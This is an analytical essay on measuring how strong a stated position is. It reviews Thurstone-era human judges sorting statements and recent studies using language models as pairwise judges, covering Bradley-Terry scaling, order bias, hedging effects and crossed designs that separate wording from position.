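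Correlations this high allow more disagreement than they seem to. For example, one group of judges might space eleven statements evenly from 1 to 11, while a second group agrees on eight of them but places the middle three two piles lower. The second group would then rate the neutral statement at 6 as hostile as the one at 4, yet the two sets of values would still correlate at 0.96, because the statements at the ends dominate the calculation. If Hinckley's statements were spread evenly over the scale, two sets of values could correlate at 0.935 and still typically differ by about one pile, even after allowing for any overall shift.

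The hostile white students also placed statements an average of 0.27 of a pile further towards the favourable end than the favourable white students did, so each group placed the statements slightly further from its own side than the other group did. Hinckley thought this was probably unimportant, partly because the difference was only 0.17 for the 32 statements on the finished scale. For all 114 statements, however, an average of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.55 is about five standard errors from zero. That overstates the certainty, since the same judges sorted every statement and a few unusual judges could shift them all.

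Hinckley's other evidence that emotion did not distort the sorting is incomplete. The exercise caused such resentment at one Black college that about half the class refused to take part. The other half sorted the statements much as everyone else did, but the students who felt most strongly may well have been the ones who refused.

### The judges whom Hinckley left out

The most serious doubt about the result concerns Hinckley's rule for excluding judges. He noticed that some judges, especially Black judges, bunched the statements into a few piles. He attributed this to carelessness and a poor ability to tell the statements apart, and dropped anyone who had placed 30 or more of the 114 statements in one pile. He does not report how many people this removed.

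Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif returned to the question in 1952. According to LaFave and Sherif (1968), in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, they found that judges with widely different views on the position of Black Americans placed some statements differently, especially the supposedly neutral ones. In related work they let judges choose how many piles to use, and Black judges who strongly favoured equality typically used fewer than moderate white judges did. Bunching statements together might therefore be a sign of conviction. If so, Hinckley's rule had removed the judges whose sorting would have been evidence against his conclusion.

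LaFave and Sherif tested this with 25 descriptions of people, such as "the individual who would prevent Negroes from voting". Their 317 participants were 95 students at a Black university, 78 members of a Southern white fraternity known for its attachment to tradition, and 144 other white students. Participants could sort the descriptions into as many piles as they liked. Five or more piles were used by 7 per cent of the Black students, 23 per cent of the fraternity members and 36 per cent of the other white students. LaFave and Sherif included the fraternity to answer the objection that Black students used fewer piles because they had had worse schooling. The fraternity members also used fewer piles than the other white students, though their views varied a good deal.

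Nearly 69 per cent of the Black students used three piles or fewer. Anyone who sorted 114 statements into three piles would put at least 38 in one, and Hinckley would have discarded the result. The percentages don't apply directly to Hinckley's study, because he told his judges to use eleven piles and labelled all eleven. But a careless judge and a committed one can produce the same pattern, and his rule for discarding judges can't distinguish them. He showed that judges with opposed attitudes agree closely if they are willing to make fine distinctions.

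LaFave and Sherif's evidence that committed judges displace the ambiguous middle items is much weaker than their evidence about the number of piles. They report that, with one exception, placements were more scattered for items in the middle than for items at the ends. To compare people who had used different numbers of piles, they gave an item in pile p out of k the value 100p/(k + 1). A judge with three piles can place a moderate item at 50, but a judge with two has to put it at 33 or 67. An item at the low end gets 25 from the first judge and 33 from the second. Middle items will therefore scatter more whenever some judges use few piles, even if everybody agrees on the order.

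Psychologists also disagreed about what causes displacement. One idea came from experiments with weights. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* describes judges who rated weights on a six-point scale after lifting another weight, the anchor, which the experimenters told them belonged in the top category. The hypothesis was that an anchor at or just beyond the end of the series draws judgments towards it, while a remote one pushes them away. When people judge opinions, their own position might serve as the anchor. A firm abolitionist would then see a mildly critical statement about capital punishment as closer to abolition than it is, and a neutral one as closer to support.

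Harry Upshaw proposed a different explanation in 1962. As Swindell summarises it, a judge's ratings depend on the range of the statements and on where the judge's own view falls relative to it. Upshaw suspected that Hovland and Sherif had found displacement because their judges held views more extreme than any of the statements. LaFave and Sherif replied that their own set of statements reached both extremes, from a white person who would marry a Black person to someone who would rather see all Black people dead. Their test of displacement was not very sound, which weakens this reply. Upshaw later argued that people with different views use the rating categories differently, much as they might use different language, and that this does not make the scale values invalid.

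Hinckley had pointed out that two judges with the same attitude may have different standards. Sitting down to eat with a Black person could seem the height of social recognition to one judge, and much less remarkable to another who lived where it was customary. He warned that panels with different standards could produce "two quite different sets of scale values" from the same statements, but left the problem for later. Similarly, a proposal to execute only murderers might look severe to a judge in a country that abolished executions long ago, and lenient to one in a country that executes people for drug offences.

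### What pairs can correct

In all these experiments, judges sorted statements into piles, which may have caused some of the trouble. *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* notes that the way people group items into categories can vary with their attitude "even when order remains constant". A committed judge who puts 40 statements into a pile marked "hostile" might still be able to say which of any two is more hostile. Paired comparison requires only that judgment, so it should avoid any displacement caused by how judges use the categories. It also gives judges no categories in which to bunch statements, a pattern that a researcher could mistake for carelessness.

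Paired comparison can't remove every effect of the judge's attitude, because distances between statements still depend on how often judges disagree. Suppose 84 per cent of supporters of capital punishment call statement B more favourable to it than statement A, but only 69 per cent of opponents do, perhaps because they find both about equally appalling. The two groups agree on the order, but the distance is 0.99 on the supporters' scale and 0.50 on the opponents'. Hinckley's results do not rule this out, because they concern mainly the middle of each statement's placements, and two groups can agree on that while differing in how well they tell neighbouring statements apart.

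Pairs also wouldn't help if some judges go by policy and others by tone. But a judge who switches between the two standards may choose in circles, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Swindell describes a method that Maurice Kendall published in 1948 for counting the circles in one person's choices. Ten statements form 120 groups of three, and someone who guessed every time would choose in a circle in about 30 of them. A judge with far fewer circles is applying some consistent standard, though the count doesn't show which one.

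In Kendall's method, a judge must compare every statement with every other, which limits how many statements a researcher can use. Swindell found that few researchers had tried more than thirty statements and that most used fewer than ten. With so few, it is hard to include several wordings of each position.

### Different words, same values

Peterson and Thurstone had two wordings of a whole scale, on the punishment of criminals, but they gave both the same values and so seem to have assumed that the two were equivalent. This is especially hard to accept for one pair of items, which both have a value of 2.3. The original is "Punishment is wasteful of human life", and the simplified version is "We cannot make a good citizen of a criminal if we punish him." The first is about what punishment wastes and the second is about whether it works, so someone could easily believe either without the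 other.

The assumption affects one of their results. Peterson and Thurstone gave the simplified version to schoolchildren in Watseka, Illinois, and the original to students at Knox College, before and after each group saw the film *The Criminal Code*. Before the film, the schoolchildren averaged 5.30 and the college students 4.95, and the researchers concluded that the college students were less in favour of punishment. But the two groups read different wordings, and a person's score was the median value of the statements he or she endorsed. If the simpler wording made some of the lenient statements harder to accept, the schoolchildren would have looked more punitive than they were. A few altered statements do not move a median far, so the error may be small, but its size cannot be determined from the study.

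The finding about the film is safer. Scores fell by 0.50 among the schoolchildren and by 0.49 among the college students. Each group answered the same version both times, so a flaw in the wording that shifted everyone's score equally would cancel out. Likewise, comparing a language model's answers to the same questions before and after an update is safer than comparing two models' answers to different questions.

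### Changing the task

Andrich's 1995 study of attitudes to capital punishment gave the same people two tasks with identically worded statements. The 41 participants said whether they agreed or disagreed with each of eight statements, and chose between five of them in pairs, because pairing all eight would have taken too long. Each of the five came first in two of its four pairs, so none could benefit from always being read first. Andrich used an unfolding model designed for each task to compute positions for the statements and the people. The two sets of positions correlated at 0.98 for the five statements and 0.84 for the people.

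The first figure is less remarkable than it looks, because any two methods that put the five statements, which ranged from strong opposition to strong support, in the same order would agree closely. If one method spaced them evenly and the other made the last gap five times as wide as the rest, the values would still correlate at 0.91. The correlation of 0.84 for people is more informative. It means that the two tasks share about 70 per cent of their variation, which is respectable given that each person's position depended on only eight answers in one task and ten choices in the other.

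Andrich, like Hinckley, left some people out. He dropped four whose agreements and disagreements made no sense given the expected order of the statements, and suggested that they had been distracted or had trouble understanding the language. He defended this by noting that the model also fitted the paired choices better without them, which suggests that their answers were more than random slips in one task. But he also allowed that they might have interpreted the statements differently from everyone else. If so, dropping them removed evidence about wording. He thought that interviews would have been the best way to find out.

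Agreement between the two tasks is little evidence about the effect of wording, since both used the same statements. If people avoid the word "hideous" both when they agree or disagree with statements and when they choose between them, the two scales will match. Both tasks also measured endorsement, so the high correlation does not show that a panel judging the statements' strength would have produced the same scale.

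Thurstone, Hinckley and Andrich each gave everyone in a study the same items, so none of them could see the effect of rewording an item. Any of them could have tested this with their existing methods by asking judges to compare "Prohibition has been tried and has failed" with the version that calls it a "miserable failure", which takes nearly the same position. If judges chose the angrier version 60 per cent of the time, the two would be 0.25 apart on the scale. An experiment with 200 judges, fewer than a quarter of the number Hinckley recruited, would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

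## Language models as judges of how strong a position is

Fatigue has limited human judges to small sets of statements, but a language model can compare thousands of pairs. If the researcher sends each pair as a separate request, the model has no memory of earlier pairs and can't change its standard partway through, as Thurstone's students may have done, though it can still apply the wrong standard to every pair.

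### From senators to statements

The approach began with Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), who in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names of two US senators and asked which was more liberal. They covered all 5,151 pairs of 102 senators three times and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the answers. They used pairs partly because ChatGPT often returned incomplete or inconsistent lists when asked to rank the whole Senate. The resulting scale correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure of senators' ideology, which is based on their votes. Much of that correlation comes from telling Democrats from Republicans, and it was lower within each party, at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

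ChatGPT's scale also reflected the senators' reputations. With the other measures held constant, it was more closely associated with political activists' perceptions of the senators (0.62) than with the senators' votes (0.44). Chuck Grassley ranked as the 48th most conservative senator by votes but the 8th by ChatGPT's comparisons, which the researchers attributed to public stands such as his support for Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. If a model recognises the author of a statement, the author's reputation could affect its judgment in the same way, so anyone scaling statements should remove names first.

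When the researchers asked ChatGPT which of two Republicans was more liberal, it often replied that neither was, so for those pairs they asked which was more conservative. A judge might also answer "neither" when asked which of two enthusiastic defences of the death penalty is more opposed to it.

Later work extended the method to European parties and offered a reason why comparisons suit language models. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22 per cent of the time, below the 38 per cent they would have scored by always giving the same answer.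 Attia and Chudziak suggest that this is because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely say how much either cares. These models were answering from memory, whereas a judge comparing two statements can read both, so it may not share this weakness.

### The procedure with texts

Wu and colleagues proposed comparing texts, such as campaign material, as a next step. To apply this to capital punishment, a researcher collects statements about it, removes names, and draws a sample of pairs. The sample doesn't need to include every pair, because the Bradley-Terry model can link two statements that were each compared with the same third statement. The researcher then asks the language model which statement in each pair is more opposed to capital punishment, usually allowing a tie, and repeats the question with the order reversed. After fitting the Bradley-Terry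 model, the researcher checks a subset of the language model's judgments against people's.

Thurstone derived the distances between statements from disagreement among judges, but a single language model may give the same answer every time, which implies infinite distances. Software avoids these with regularisation, a penalty that pulls the values together, but then the penalty determines the spacing. Four statements that the model always put in the same order would get the same values whether they were almost identical or very different.

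Researchers therefore need some variation in the answers. They can let the model answer with some randomness, combine several models, or record the probability that a model assigns to each answer. In the study of European parties, Di Leo and colleagues instead asked each question seven times and kept only the most common answer, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026). This makes the order more reliable but discards what a four-to-three split shows about the distance between two positions.

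### PairScale and the abortion comments

In *PAIRSCALE*, Sarkar, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to Reddit comments from a conservative community and a Democratic one. Ordinary stance detection, which labels a text as for, against or neutral, is of little use in such communities. They had GPT-4o label the conservative community's comments on abortion, and it marked 64 per cent of those from 2015 and 68 per cent of those from 2019 as against abortion. That label covers both someone who would allow abortion in some circumstances and someone who would punish the doctor.

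PairScale does not compare the comments themselves. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, first reads each comment with the discussion around it and lists the attitudes it conveys, including unstated ones, in short, simple sentences. For example, one commenter responded to a plan for New York City to fund abortions with "If I don't get a say, then I shouldn't have to pay." The model turned this into a statement that taxpayers should not fund abortions if they have no say in the matter. The same model then compares pairs of these statements and picks the one more against abortion, or answers that they tie or aren't comparable. Each statement enters at least 50 comparisons. These are some of the scores from 2022, where higher means more opposed to abortion:

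| Community | Extracted statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Abortion takes the life of a human being | 0.20 |
| Conservative | Abortion supporters manipulate public opinion with false stories | 0.13 |
| Conservative | Abortion should be regulated, not banned | −0.08 |
| Democratic | Abortion bans can cause immense harm and suffering | −0.09 |
| Democratic | The pro-life movement is about controlling women's bodies | −0.11 |
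| Democratic | Giving women the right to choose is a common sense issue | −0.18 |

The order is sensible, and tone doesn't seem to dominate it. Of the last two statements, the attack on the pro-life movement is more hostile, but the calmer one gets the more extreme score. The distances are harder to believe, because a gap of 0.38 between the top and bottom statements means, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the judge would call the top one more opposed to abortion only 59 per cent of the time. A competent judge would be much surer. Sarkar and colleagues used regularisation, which has probably pushed the scores closer together, so they are better read as ranks than as distances.

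Sarkar and colleagues added statements adapted from opinion surveys to the comparisons and tracked where each fell among the community's own statements. The statement that abortion should be illegal in all circumstances stayed at the extreme throughout, while the one about penalties for whoever pays for an abortion became less extreme relative to other views between 2017 and 2020. A researcher could place a chatbot's answers among human statements in the same way, without having to interpret the raw numbers.

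Rewriting comments as plain statements before the judge sees them removes some of their wording, which should help isolate stance. But it can also change the stance. One commenter wrote "We're dealing with people who think murder is no big deal", and the model extracted the statement that pro-abortion individuals are immoral. The comment calls abortion murder, but the extracted statement only criticises the people who support it. Sarkar and colleagues warn that the model may also tone down or leave out extreme views.

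Their instructions also give the judge a second standard. For immigration, the other issue they studied, they ask the judge which attitude is more against immigration. If both are equally against it, the judge should choose the one with "a more negative view of immigration". A judge who took the first standard to mean policy and the second to mean feeling would break near-ties by feeling, which can produce circular rankings that no single scale can fit.

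To check the extraction step, Sarkar and colleagues showed people 150 extracted statements with the comments they came from. People rated 79 per cent of the statements as definitely or probably reasonable readings. The check on the comparisons is weaker. At least three people judged each of 150 pairs of comments, and the researchers kept only the 77 pairs that had a majority answer and nobody called non-comparable. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. PairScale's agreement with the majority was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method that compares whole comments, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

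Agreement among the people was only 0.38. A model can agree with the majority better than individuals agree with one another, because a majority vote cancels some individual quirks. But an alpha of 0.53 on the easier half of the pairs is low enough that the judge and the public could well be using different standards.

### What the Question Time figures compare

A larger study seems to show that language models agree with people much better on pairs than on single ratings. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 language models score 23,228 arguments from 30 debates on *Question Time*, a BBC television programme. The models rated each argument from 0 (left-wing) to 100 (right-wing) or marked it as not political. The abstract reports human–model agreement of 0.578 for single ratings and 0.86 for rankings checked against pairs.

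These two figures measure different things. The first comes from the single ratings, where people said only whether an argument was political, not whether it leaned left or right. The researchers compared those answers with whether the models had given the argument a score. The results section also reports an agreement of 0.578 among the models, on 800 arguments that they had classified with confidence. The median agreement between a model and the people on those arguments was 0.424.

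The second figure, 0.86, does concern position. The researchers chose 100 arguments that everyone had called political, spread across the range of model scores, and asked 936 people to judge 934 pairs drawn from them. The models did not compare arguments, so the researchers converted each model's scores into wins and losses, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these and to the human judgments, and compared the resulting rankings. Across all pairs, individual models' agreement with people ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The 0.86 is for the best model on pairs where both the people and the models were confident.

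Rankings would have produced higher agreement in any case. Each argument's place in the human ranking depends on about 19 pairs with six judgments each, or 112 judgments, while each political-or-not label depends on three. The version of alpha used for rankings also gives partial credit when an argument is placed close to its position in the other ranking, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no label. Because the arguments were spread from left to right, a model could also get much of the order right without fine distinctions. The models did much worse on individual pairs. The best of those listed scored about 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

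The study can't show that people judge political position better by comparing arguments in pairs, because nobody rated the arguments' positions one at a time. Judgments on individual pairs were quite noisy. All three people gave the same answer for 28 per cent of pairs when asked which argument was more left-wing, and for 23 per cent when asked which was more right-wing. If they had chosen at random among the three possible answers, all three would have agreed 11 per cent of the time.

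Robinson and colleagues have better evidence that the ranking stays similar when the question changes. The ranking from the "more left-wing" question, once reversed, agreed with the ranking from the "more right-wing" question at 0.889. As with Thurstone's five questions about nationalities, only the question changed, so this doesn't show how rewording the arguments would affect the ranking.

### Scoring statements one at a time

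The models in that study produced good rankings without comparing anything, which raises the question of whether a model needs to see pairs at all. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested this on three sets of political texts. Human judges had already compared the texts in pairs, deciding which showed more fear of immigration, more negativity (in campaign advertisements) or more grandstanding (in congressional hearings). The researchers scaled those judgments with the Bradley-Terry model and tested how well language models could reproduce the resulting scores.

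Models asked for a score from 1 to 9 tend to give mostly the same few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the probabilities are 60 per cent for 6, 30 per cent for 7 and 10 per cent for 8, the model will usually answer 6, but the weighted average is 6.5. Two texts that both get a 6 can then receive different scores.

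These results are for the two largest models, each given five worked examples. The rank correlation measures how closely a method's ranking matches the human ranking, and the error is how far its scores typically are from the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, single scores | Error, pairs | Error, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
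| Fear, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fear, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Negativity, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Negativity, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Grandstanding, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Grandstanding, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Single scores reproduced the order better in five of the six cases, but paired comparisons had the smaller error on distances in five. That advantage may come partly from the human reference scale, which was also built from paired comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging does little when a model is almost certain of its answer, which is why Llama's scores stayed bunched together.

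Licht and colleagues note that people, unlike these models, rank texts better when they compare them in pairs. This may be because someone rating a hundred texts has to keep the same standard in mind throughout, while a model gets the same instructions afresh each time. In Attia and Chudziak's results, direct comparison by models was right about the top or bottom party 60 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for an order derived from the models' separate placements of each party. With only 36 cases, that difference could easily be chance.

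If only the order of a model's statements matters, single scores take less computation than comparisons and avoid any effect of which text comes first. They may also be less sensitive to style, since *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges favour assertive and wordy answers more when comparing than when scoring. But single scores always produce an order, so they can't reveal circular judgements (A over B, B over C, C over A). Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold the probabilities. None of the three tasks measured stance. Negativity and grandstanding are largely matters of tone, so success on them doesn't guarantee success at judging how far a proposal goes.

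### Order bias and random error

A judge that compares two texts may favour the one it reads first, or the one it reads second. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, had six models choose the better text in each pair, in both orders, using 100 texts of each of five kinds. The method needs no correct answers, because it finds the error rate that would make a perfectly consistent ranking as inconsistent as the one observed. The estimated error rates were mostly between 0 and 20 per cent for advertising slogans, poems and scientific abstracts. They were between 20 and 50 per cent for paragraphs of random or invented words, where no text is better than another.

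ChatGPT's comparisons of poems had an estimated error rate of 13 per cent, yet ChatGPT changed its choice in 39 per cent of pairs when the order was reversed. If every comparison were equally error-prone, as Li assumes, an error rate of 13 per cent would produce contradictions in only 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or 23 per cent, of pairs. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the errors fall mainly on poems of similar quality, where they have little effect on the ranking. Statements with similar positions but different wording would also be close pairs, so an average error rate may greatly understate how often a model misjudges them.

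This method also counts a choice as an error only when it departs from the judge's own ranking, so a judge that always chose the longer text would have an error rate of zero. Despite low error rates, the six models agreed little with one another, and their rankings of the slogans correlated at 0.34 at most.

Some newer models still show order bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured it in three models that compared summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent judgements on 908 samples when the order changed. In 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first.

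The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the answers. This stops either statement from gaining an advantage from its position, but *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that it also shrinks the measured distances between statements. Let D be the share of the time a judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the share it picks the second. Small distances then shrink to about 1 − D² of their true size. If a judge picks the first text 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.8 and small distances shrink to about 36 per cent of their true size.

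Large distances shrink proportionally less. Suppose this judge compares four statements, each 1 unit from the next on the Bradley-Terry scale. After averaging, neighbouring statements appear 0.39 apart, so the first and last should be 1.17 apart, but comparing them directly gives 1.68. A judge with strong order bias can therefore fail the check on whether distances add up, while a judge with a consistent preference for angry language would pass it.

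Order bias is also easier to correct than a response to wording. The researcher knows which statement came first and can swap them, so the model can include a separate term for order. Liu and colleagues also include a term for length, but they point out that such corrections can fail if a feature of the text correlates with the quality being measured. If the longest statements in a pool are also the most extreme, researchers may be unable to tell from the votes whether the judge is responding to length or extremity.

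### What agreement with people proves

Researchers usually validate a model's judgments by comparing them with people's. High agreement is enough if the aim is to predict how strong a position will seem to readers. But wording may affect people's judgments of stance too, and a model that matches those judgments will then have the same error.

Choosing a language model judge by how often it agrees with people can favour the wrong model. In the invented example with k = 0.5, statement C takes a milder position than B, but 69 per cent of people call C stronger because it is angrier. A model that gave anger the same weight would agree with the majority, while one that judged position alone would choose B and be marked wrong. The researcher would then choose the model that is more influenced by tone. Better instructions to the human judges might help, but only if people can follow them.

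To test whether a judge tracks stance, a researcher needs some pairs with a known answer, in which the researcher has written the milder demand in angrier language. Agreement on ordinary comments, however high, cannot replace this test.

Paired comparison will produce a scale even when only the wording differs. In the *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), a language model wrote abstracts from the same content in the styles of different personas. A second model judged which abstract in each pair made stronger or more sensationalised claims, and the Bradley-Terry model turned those judgments into a scale of rhetorical strength. To the extent that the abstracts kept the same content, distances on that scale measure differences in wording.

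## Experiments that change the wording and keep the position

A researcher can easily construct a pair with a known answer by writing two demands, one of which clearly goes further, and putting each into two kinds of wording. If judges attend only to position, they will pick the further-reaching demand equally often in every combination of wordings. The size of any change in that rate shows how much wording affects their judgments.

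### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every position appears in every wording. Take two demands about capital punishment and two ways of wording them:

| | Hedged | Vehement |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow demand | Perhaps the state should stop executing people for drug offences. | It is barbaric, and the state should stop executing people for drug offences. |
| Broad demand | Perhaps the state should stop executing people for any crime. | It is barbaric, and the state should stop executing people for any crime. |

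Suppose that the step from the narrow demand to the broad one is worth 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, where distances are log-odds, and that vehement wording is worth 0.8 more than hedged wording. (Both numbers are invented.) The broad demand then wins these shares of its contests with the narrow one:

| Broad demand | Narrow demand | Distance | Broad demand wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Hedged | 1.2 | 77% |
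| Vehement | Vehement | 1.2 | 77% |
| Hedged | Vehement | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 60% |
| Vehement | Hedged | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 88% |

An analyst who has only the votes can estimate the effects of position and wording from the last two rows. Shares of 60 and 88 per cent correspond to log-odds of 0.4 and 2.0. The effect of position is half their sum, 1.2, and the effect of wording is half their difference, 0.8. With 200 judgments on each pair, both estimates would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the analyst could detect a wording effect much smaller than 0.8.

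Two further pairs each present one demand in both wordings, and the vehement version should win 69 per cent of the time in each pair. These pairs test whether wording has the same effect at both positions. If the vehement version won 69 per cent of the time for the narrow demand but only 55 per cent for the broad one, no single number would describe the effect of vehemence. That could happen if judges thought ending all executions was the most extreme position possible, however calmly it was stated.

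One set of four sentences shows only how judges respond to one "perhaps" and one "barbaric", so a researcher needs many sets on different issues. This set also can't show how much of the 0.8 comes from the hedge and how much from the angry word. Adding a plain version of each demand would separate the two effects. For example, the hedge might lower the score by 0.5 compared with plain wording, and the angry word might raise it by 0.3.

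Researchers have built tools that could produce such sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) provides a prompt for rewriting a sentence with a chosen hedge and a lexicon of hedging expressions, each with a distribution showing how confident it sounds to a group of language models. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers made explanations hedged, neutral or confident by swapping single words. They assigned the tone at random and checked that the swaps didn't change the length.

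Researchers also have to choose the wording of the neutral version. In *Critical or Compliant?*, it contains words such as "likely" and "suggests", which other researchers would count as hedges. A hedge will seem to have a smaller effect when compared with that version than with a sentence that has no such words, so effect sizes from different experiments are not directly comparable.

### Hedges and language model judges

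*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports the experiment closest to this design, though it varies whether an answer is correct instead of what position it takes. The researchers assembled 823 instructions, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They had GPT-4o add a phrase to the answers expressing uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but") or certainty ("very confidently"), chosen from the twenty of each kind that language models use most. People then checked that the phrases fitted and that it was still clear which answer was correct. Five language models judged which answer in each pair was correct, seeing every pair in both orders.

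The first three columns of figures show how often each judge chose correctly. The last two apply the half-sum and half-difference calculation to those percentages.

| Judge | No hedges | Only correct answer hedged | Only incorrect answer hedged | Value of being correct | Cost of a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
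| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 2.6 | 0.6 |

When only the correct answer has a hedge, Llama-3-8B chooses the wrong one more than half the time. The hedge lowers Llama's accuracy by 30 points and GPT-4o's by 5. The two models differ much less in log-odds, where the hedge lowers the log-odds of a correct choice by 1.4 for Llama and 0.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o makes few errors mainly because it favors the correct answer much more strongly before any hedge is added, and it would not have that advantage with two statements that take nearly the same position. These log-odds are rough because they pool easy and hard pairs, which tends to understate the effect on any one pair.

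A second test in the same work used more evenly matched answers. Llama-3-70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both answers, one or neither might be correct. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added hedges to them, a drop of 1.6 in log-odds.

When both answers had hedges, the effects roughly cancelled on average, and no judge's accuracy changed by more than four points. Llama-3-8B still changed its verdict on 22 per cent of pairs, but nearly as many changes were for the worse as for the better. Putting the same kind of hedge on every statement therefore removes most of the bias but still adds noise.

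Expressions of certainty also counted against an answer, though less than hedges did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 90.9 per cent when only the correct answer contained one, which suggests that the judges were not just rewarding confidence. One of the researchers' examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", so the judges may have been marking down clumsy sentences. Part of the penalty for hedges may have the same cause. An experiment on stance would need a control version with an equally awkward addition unrelated to confidence.

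All of these questions have correct answers, so applying the results to capital punishment is an inference. A correct answer is still correct when hedged, so a judge who marks it down for the hedge has made a mistake. But a judge asked which of two statements takes the stronger position may have good reason to count a hedge. The results show that language models are sensitive to hedges, but not that this sensitivity would be a mistake when comparing positions.

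The five judges also date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may be less sensitive, since the stronger models in the table mostly were, but even in this experiment some strong models were still sensitive. In a separate task, the judges marked single answers against a reference answer. Adding hedges to one set of correct answers cut the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7 to 73.7 per cent, while GPT-4-turbo's share rose slightly.

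A judge also has to work out how much doubt a hedge expresses. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten language models to turn phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely" into numbers. Each number had to reflect how sure the speaker was, regardless of the model's own knowledge of the statement. Seven of the ten models gave numbers much like people's. But whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than it affected people's.

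Questions about capital punishment have no agreed set of correct answers, but a model may still treat some claims about it as settled. If it has learned that executions do not deter murder, it might read "executions probably don't deter murder" as more certain than "executions probably deter murder". This would resemble the displacement that Hovland and Sherif reported in committed human judges. Editing the hedge would not remove the effect, because the model would read the same hedge as expressing a different degree of certainty on each side of the debate.

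### Hedges, length and human readers

The work on language model judges includes a small check with people, who seemed to ignore hedges. Nine people marked three versions of the same 100 answers against a reference answer, with three people on each version. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain answers, 87.3 per cent for answers with expressions of certainty and 87.0 per cent for hedged answers. They had little reason to care how confident the writer sounded, because they could see the reference answer. Still, the markers agreed less on hedged answers (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on plain ones (0.79). With three markers per version this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if people differ in how they read a hedge.

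People respond much more to wording when they have nothing to check an answer against. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them. In one condition, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34 per cent of those turns, compared with 59 per cent without the hedges. Ratings of the AI's confidence fell by 50 points, while estimates of how likely it was to be correct fell by only 17.

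The gap between 50 and 17 points matters for scaling because the size of the hedging effect depends on what judges are asked. Readers treated the hedge mainly as information about the speaker and only partly as information about the claim, so asking how confident a statement sounds would produce a much larger effect than asking whether it is right. Judges asked which statement takes the "stronger" position could interpret the question either way.

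Length can affect perceived confidence too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested three levels of uncertainty language and three lengths of explanation, and reports that both affected people's confidence in a language model's answer. The answers were factual and the participants were not experts, so they had to rely partly on how an explanation looked. Length may matter less when someone compares two statements on capital punishment, because they can see directly what policy each one supports.

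*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI comments changed people's minds about factual claims and about contested opinions from a Reddit debating community. The 304 American participants read comments that varied in amount of detail and in tone, which was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). A language model rewrote each plain comment in the other two tones, with instructions not to change the content. Participants marked their own view on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and said which side they thought the AI was on.

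Compared with hedged comments, plain ones moved people 5.8 points further towards the AI's side and emphatic ones 3.4 points further. Adding emphasis to plain wording therefore seems to have made comments less persuasive. These estimates combine the factual and contested items, so they don't show how large the effect was for opinions alone. They also don't measure how strong the comments seemed to readers, and people may reject an emphatic comment because it seems extreme.

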